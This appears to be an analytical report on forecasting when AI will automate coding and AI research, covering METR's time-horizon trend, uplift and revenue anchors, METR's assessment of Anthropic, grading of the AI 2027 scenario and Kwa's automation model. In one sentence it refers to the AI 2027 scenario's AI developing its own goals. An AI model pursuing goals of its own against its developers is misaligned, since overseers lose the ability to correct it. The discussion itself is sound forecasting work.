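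Commercial evidence suggested the same. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

The August medians came with very different degrees of confidence. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters said their dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown. A policy that slowed AI development would therefore delay the milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

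### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August the forecasters added two other ways to set the required effective compute, because the required horizon and the shape of the curve were both so uncertain. Each forecaster chose how to weight these against the time horizon.

They favored coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assumed that the excess above 1 grows exponentially:

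wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

With Kokotajlo's medians (a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20), the wait is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Lifland and colleagues got May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
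| Current uplift of 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The dates span less than three years, even though Kokotajlo treats the lowest value for current uplift as close to a minimum. This improves on the horizon method, in which the growth factor alone could move the date by two decades.

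The doubling time is based on little data, however. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the excess over 1 grew 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, or doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower. Some of the apparent growth could come from a change of method, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

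A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog questioned the target instead. The commenter argued that AI may produce nothing without someone to direct it, however much it speeds up a human coder, so uplift isn't evidence that a company could do without its engineers. The full model partly addresses this objection by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do keeps rising until it covers all of them. If AI couldn't do a few important tasks, a company could reach an uplift of 20 and still need people.

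The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year of progress at the August pace. The forecasters extended this relation to the revenue they expected a company to have when it first built an Automated Coder. They assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year because they expected a slowdown. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

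All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He set the inputs before calculating the results, but he chose them for all three anchors with a view of the right answer already in mind, and the group acknowledges that this may have biased them unconsciously. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had produced the estimates.

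### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks there. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most earlier information of this kind had come from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

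METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

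Outsiders cannot check most of the rest because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR that these were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted important parts of the case for this finding too.

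In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A twofold speedup of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

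1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute is another. If each normally contributes about half and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve about three times as fast to double the total. Because the size of the speedup is uncertain, she uses two to three times.
2. Algorithmic progress needs experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, which gives four to nine times.
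3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses the uplift is about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a labor uplift of about 12, which is consistent with Cotra's result. But METR's uplift studies have found this kind of report unreliable, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that AI doubles the speed of overall progress. If AI made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same first two steps would give a labor uplift of about 2.6.

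METR's own time horizons show much less acceleration. The leading horizon doubled about every 3.2 months between November 2025 and September 2026, compared with every three to four months in 2024 and 2025 across METR's different task sets, a speedup of at most about 1.3 times. Measurement error could be hiding a larger speedup, as high as 1.8 times if the September horizon was really 92 hours instead of 40. The horizons also come from several companies, and Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest. Still, the horizons fit METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers better than 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

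### The move to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for their new forecasts.

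They converted it into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone. The arithmetic is roughly 80% of the 0.9 by which Anthropic's pace exceeded its old one, plus 1. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
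| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |

The first four methods extrapolate something other than the time horizon. For the first, the forecasters had to estimate research taste, which nobody measures as regularly as METR measures horizons. These methods are also less independent than they look, because several use data from the same company over the same year.

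The February date is the least convincing. Few simulations matched 1.7, and in the typical one that did, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The evidence for that level of taste is mixed. In August, Halstead cited early results from the research group P-Zero in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But METR did not find any of the evaluations designed by models useful, and Epoch AI would not have accepted the best models' work from an employee. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

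They could not determine why their model had been so wrong. Once AI is close to fully automating coding, it may speed up research much more than the model allows. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high. If the true overall speedup is 1.4, as the data from all developers suggest, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.3, and the model needs far less correction.

### Google's opposite finding

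Google had reported the month before that AI was not significantly speeding up its research from end to end, although it had automated some components. Both findings may be true, because Google assessed the whole research process, while METR's twofold figure is for results on well-specified tasks, where AI helps most. Anthropic may also have automated more of its work than Google has.

If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, its models should by now be pulling away from everyone else's, but in September OpenAI's best model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Either OpenAI had sped up about as much, Anthropic had started from behind, or the acceleration was smaller than METR's central estimate. Another year of scores would help distinguish these explanations.

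Both reports are imperfect evidence. Google judged its own research and had a reason to present its models as under control. METR is independent, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

### Grading AI 2027

The forecasters also check how fast events are moving compared with their scenario. A grade of 100% means that reality is keeping up and 50% that it takes twice as long. The grade converts directly into a date:

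arrival = April 2025 + (time to the milestone in the scenario / pace)

The AI 2027 scenario reaches an Automated Coder at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would delay the milestone to late 2027. By August the group estimated 70 to 90%, which would put it between March and October 2027. These dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even through the very fast progress the scenario describes for 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, their February estimate implied full coding automation in mid-2028.

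The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The February pace ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on how the forecasters averaged such results.

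Time horizons were almost exactly on schedule, with the 80% horizon growing at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario. The figure was only 66% when measured against the group's published chart, because a bug had distorted that chart.

The scenario's account of 2025, with impressive but unreliable agents, was mostly right, and so was its section on coding automation in early 2026. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government brings the country's AI companies together and concentrates their chips, but the forecasters see no sign that this has happened. They were about right on the gap between Chinese and American models, which they predicted would be six months and is estimated at seven.

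The speedup of AI research was well behind schedule in August, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. In November, it was five months ahead according to METR's figure. Research at Anthropic may have sped up sharply in between, but it is at least as likely that one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

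## How much weight the extrapolation deserves

The time horizon trend is a good guide to how agents will do on checkable software tasks over the next year, but it is poor at predicting when AI will transform the economy. The people who know the trend best mostly accept both points. They disagree about what to use instead to predict when that transformation will happen, and about whether a detailed model of its timing does more good than harm.

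### From best evidence to one method among three

In April 2026, AI Futures Project conceded that METR's trend had flaws but called it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". It added in a reply to a reader that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better, if anyone had one.

By August, time horizons were only one of three methods Lifland and colleagues used to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The others were coding uplift and revenue, and every forecaster gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9% and the other two methods the rest, according to a figure from the model's website that a reader quoted on AI Futures Project's blog. Lifland and colleagues still consider time horizons easier to measure than uplift, and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

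The weights hardly changed Kokotajlo's median, which was October 2027 with uplift alone and November 2027 overall. The forecasters' own adjustments to the model mattered more. Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

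Even after months of work on the same model with the same METR data, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 26 months earlier than Lifland's. A reader of Lifland and colleagues' August update pointed out that the two forecasts were not converging, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". If the horizon trend determined the date, the forecasts should have been closer. They did move closer in November, but mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, not the horizon trend.

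### What Kwa does and does not conclude

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper, wrote METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons. He thinks much of the criticism of the paper is a valid response to people misinterpreting it. Several of his points concern what a time horizon implies about an AI's ability to do useful work.

A company can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than ten hours to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

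Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. An agent might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. To convert horizons into a research speedup, METR would have to know how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand on tasks of different lengths. METR would need something like screen recordings to measure this.

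Kwa also mentions a result he can't explain. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, so this is some evidence against a method that treats longer tasks as harder, though freelance prices may just be a bad measure of hours.

Another problem is that AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can score, so these tasks may exaggerate agents' ability at real work. To avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic scorable tasks than the companies do, which Kwa calls hard.

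Kwa is most doubtful about horizons of months or years. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project while a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person, so he thinks there is no right answer.

He still stands by the paper's conclusions that the long-run doubling time is six to seven months and that a straight line implies a one-month horizon in about 2030. The doubling time is still a fair description of 2019 to 2025, but the 2030 date now looks much too late. For the horizon to grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to a work month no earlier than 2030, its doubling time would have to lengthen to about 19 months.

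### Whether such models should guide decisions

titotal, who criticized the curve in AI 2027, also objected to how seriously people took the forecast. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. titotal suspected that the scenario spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. A detailed model on weak foundations can then mislead people more than having no model, because they mistake the detail for evidence.

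The forecasters replied that people need some estimate to make decisions, and that nobody had produced a better one. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, regardless of any flaws in the curve.

Lifland's account of how the scenario came about supports part of titotal's complaint. In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), he says that he wrote the first version in early 2024, about a year before METR published its trend, with a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median at the time. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies mainly needed to train it on those. The team made the timelines forecast later, when moving the scenario by even a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland describes the forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. The 2027 date came before the simulation,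 so anyone who believed the date because a simulation had produced it was mistaken, and errors in the simulation are only weak evidence against it.

Lifland also told AXRP that many of the scenario's details are individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops. He thinks specific claims are worth making anyway, because other people can then say which ones they disagree with and build on the rest.

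Someone who ignores such models and plans a career or a budget without a forecast is usually assuming that not much will change. Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, but this isn't evidence that complicated models help, because Todd didn't compare people who used models with people who didn't.

Neither the AI 2027 model's forecast nor Lifland's adjustment to it was stable enough for anyone to plan around a particular year. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his forecast to 2030 because he suspected unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that 2030 now looked more right, but three months later he expected AI that could replace researchers as well as coders to arrive in 2027. The model and his adjustment still both implied that coding automation before 2030 was likely enough to prepare for, and most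 decisions depend on that.

### A simpler model without time horizons

Kwa's alternative is the eight-parameter model that METR published in February 2026. It describes how AI research automates itself with two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is compute, L is the human research staff, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. The constants α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help, and β sets how much harder further improvements become.

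The term L / (1 − f), where L is labor and f is the share of tasks AI can do, accounts for most of the speedup. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so when AI can do 75% of tasks, the whole staff works on the remaining quarter and each of those tasks gets four times as much labor. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises f again.

Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates quite all of the research and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, and by including nothing that makes capabilities grow superexponentially by themselves. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output, which Kwa calls clearly transformative.

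Although the model leaves out time horizons, it makes nearly the same assumption as the AI Futures Project's uplift method. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f). Substituting the second equation gives:

uplift − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

So uplift minus one grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. In Kwa's model, at the start of 2026, algorithms improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the midpoint of his range for 1/v (1.5 to 4.2), uplift minus one doubles about every nine months. Going from 37.5% automation (an uplift of 1.6), the midpoint of his starting range, to 99% (an uplift of 100) takes 7.4 doublings, which puts 99% automation in autumn 2031. The full simulation, in which compute growth slows after 2029, reaches 99% somewhat later.

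If we use this shortcut with Kokotajlo's August medians for current uplift and its doubling time, 99% automation would arrive in May 2029. That is probably too early, because his numbers are for coding, which AI speeds up more than research as a whole. Still, changing these two guesses moved the date by more than two years.

Kwa found that, within his ranges, the date depends mostly on v and β. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034, and a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

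An AI Futures forecaster thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model implied. The forecaster also doubted that uplift would narrow the range of dates much, because so little was known about uplift's current value or trend.

Kwa answered that even rough guesses rule out some late dates. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If automation continued along the same logistic curve, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below the 125 years that the AI Futures Model required at the median. Dates in the late 2040s would then be hard to defend. The forecaster replied that very little evidence supported either the percentages or the shape of the curve. They agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts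 by the end of 2026.

That has only partly come true, because the starting point for uplift is still very uncertain. In August, Kokotajlo considered values from 1.04 to 4. Subtracting 1 gives a range of 0.04 to 3, which spans 6.2 doublings, while time horizons of 17 and 92 hours are only 2.4 doublings apart.

### A weighting example

A forecaster who wants to use the horizon trend anyway can put probabilities on its inputs and see which one matters most. Suppose the forecaster starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and weighs the four curves used earlier. The constant pace gets 40%, because it has described recent models well, and the other three get 20% each.

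The forecaster is also unsure which horizon would be transformative, and assigns 50% probability to a work year, 25% to a work month (in case Kwa and colleagues chose the right target) and 25% to 125 work years. All three horizons are defined at a 50% success rate to keep the example simple.

| Curve | Probability | Work month (25%) | Work year (50%) | 125 work years (25%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
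| Constant, 3.6 months | 40% | April 2027 | May 2028 | June 2030 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 20% | April 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| Each doubling 20% longer | 20% | May 2027 | May 2029 | February 2040 |
| Constant, 7 months | 20% | November 2027 | December 2029 | January 2034 |

If the forecaster were certain that the work year was the right target, the median would be May 2028 and the 80% range would run from January 2028 to December 2029. If all three targets are included and the inputs are treated as independent, the median is still May 2028, but the 80% range runs from April 2027 to June 2030, and there is a 5% chance that the date is 2040 or later.

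Changing one input at a time, with the constant pace and a work year as defaults, shows where the spread comes from:

| Input | Values tried | Dates | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current horizon | 17 to 92 hours | January to September 2028 | 9 months |
| Shape of the curve | the four above | January 2028 to December 2029 | 23 months |
| Target | work month to 125 work years | April 2027 to June 2030 | 38 months |

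The forecast date depends most on the choice of target time horizon, and better measurements of current agents would do little to narrow the range of plausible targets. The shape of the growth curve is the second-largest factor, though the four curves still reach a target of 125 work years at dates more than 11 years apart.

Treating the inputs as independent probably overstates the probability of late dates. Most forecasters who think AI needs a horizon of many years, such as Lifland and Kokotajlo, also expect doublings to get easier. That combination gives November 2028 in the table, and few people defend the combination that gives 2040.

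But the example assumes that some horizon on METR's kind of task marks the date. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that none does, perhaps because judgment about research directions is the bottleneck. If the forecaster treats this case as later than 2040, the median moves a year later, to May 2029. The forecast also no longer has a 90th percentile, because only 80% of the probability has a date.

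### Questions the trend can answer

Extrapolation is easiest when predicting the best agents' time horizon on METR's tasks a few months ahead. The forecast then concerns the same kind of work as the measurement, spans only two or three doublings, and doesn't require deciding what counts as transformative. The main error so far has been assuming too slow a pace. Todd's March 2025 figures for what past trends would imply by the end of 2026 were also too low.

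A forecast that agents will reach a one-month horizon in 2027 therefore deserves considerable weight. It is useful to anyone who buys software, defends computer systems or decides which programming work to give to agents, provided the work has clear instructions and results that are easy to check. The trend is less reliable for ordinary company work, because agents succeed at it much less often and nobody has good measurements of how fast they are improving at it.

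Estimating when transformative AI will arrive requires a judgment beyond the horizon data. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought agents were unlikely to have an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and separately that they were unlikely to go from there to full automation of AI research in the time left. Reaching that horizon by then now seems to have close to even odds, since the recent pace puts it in December 2027. METR's measurements will eventually settle whether agents reached it, but not how soon full automation would follow, which depends on how much of AI research consists of work that METR can't yet score.

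Forecasters can still watch the trend for signs of change. According to AI Futures Project, very obviously superexponential growth would be a reason to expect automated coding much sooner. A return to the old pace of doubling every seven months would also show up fairly soon. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 130 hours by September 2027, compared with about 400 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. That threefold difference is larger than METR's usual error, but METR would need enough month-long tasks to measure it.
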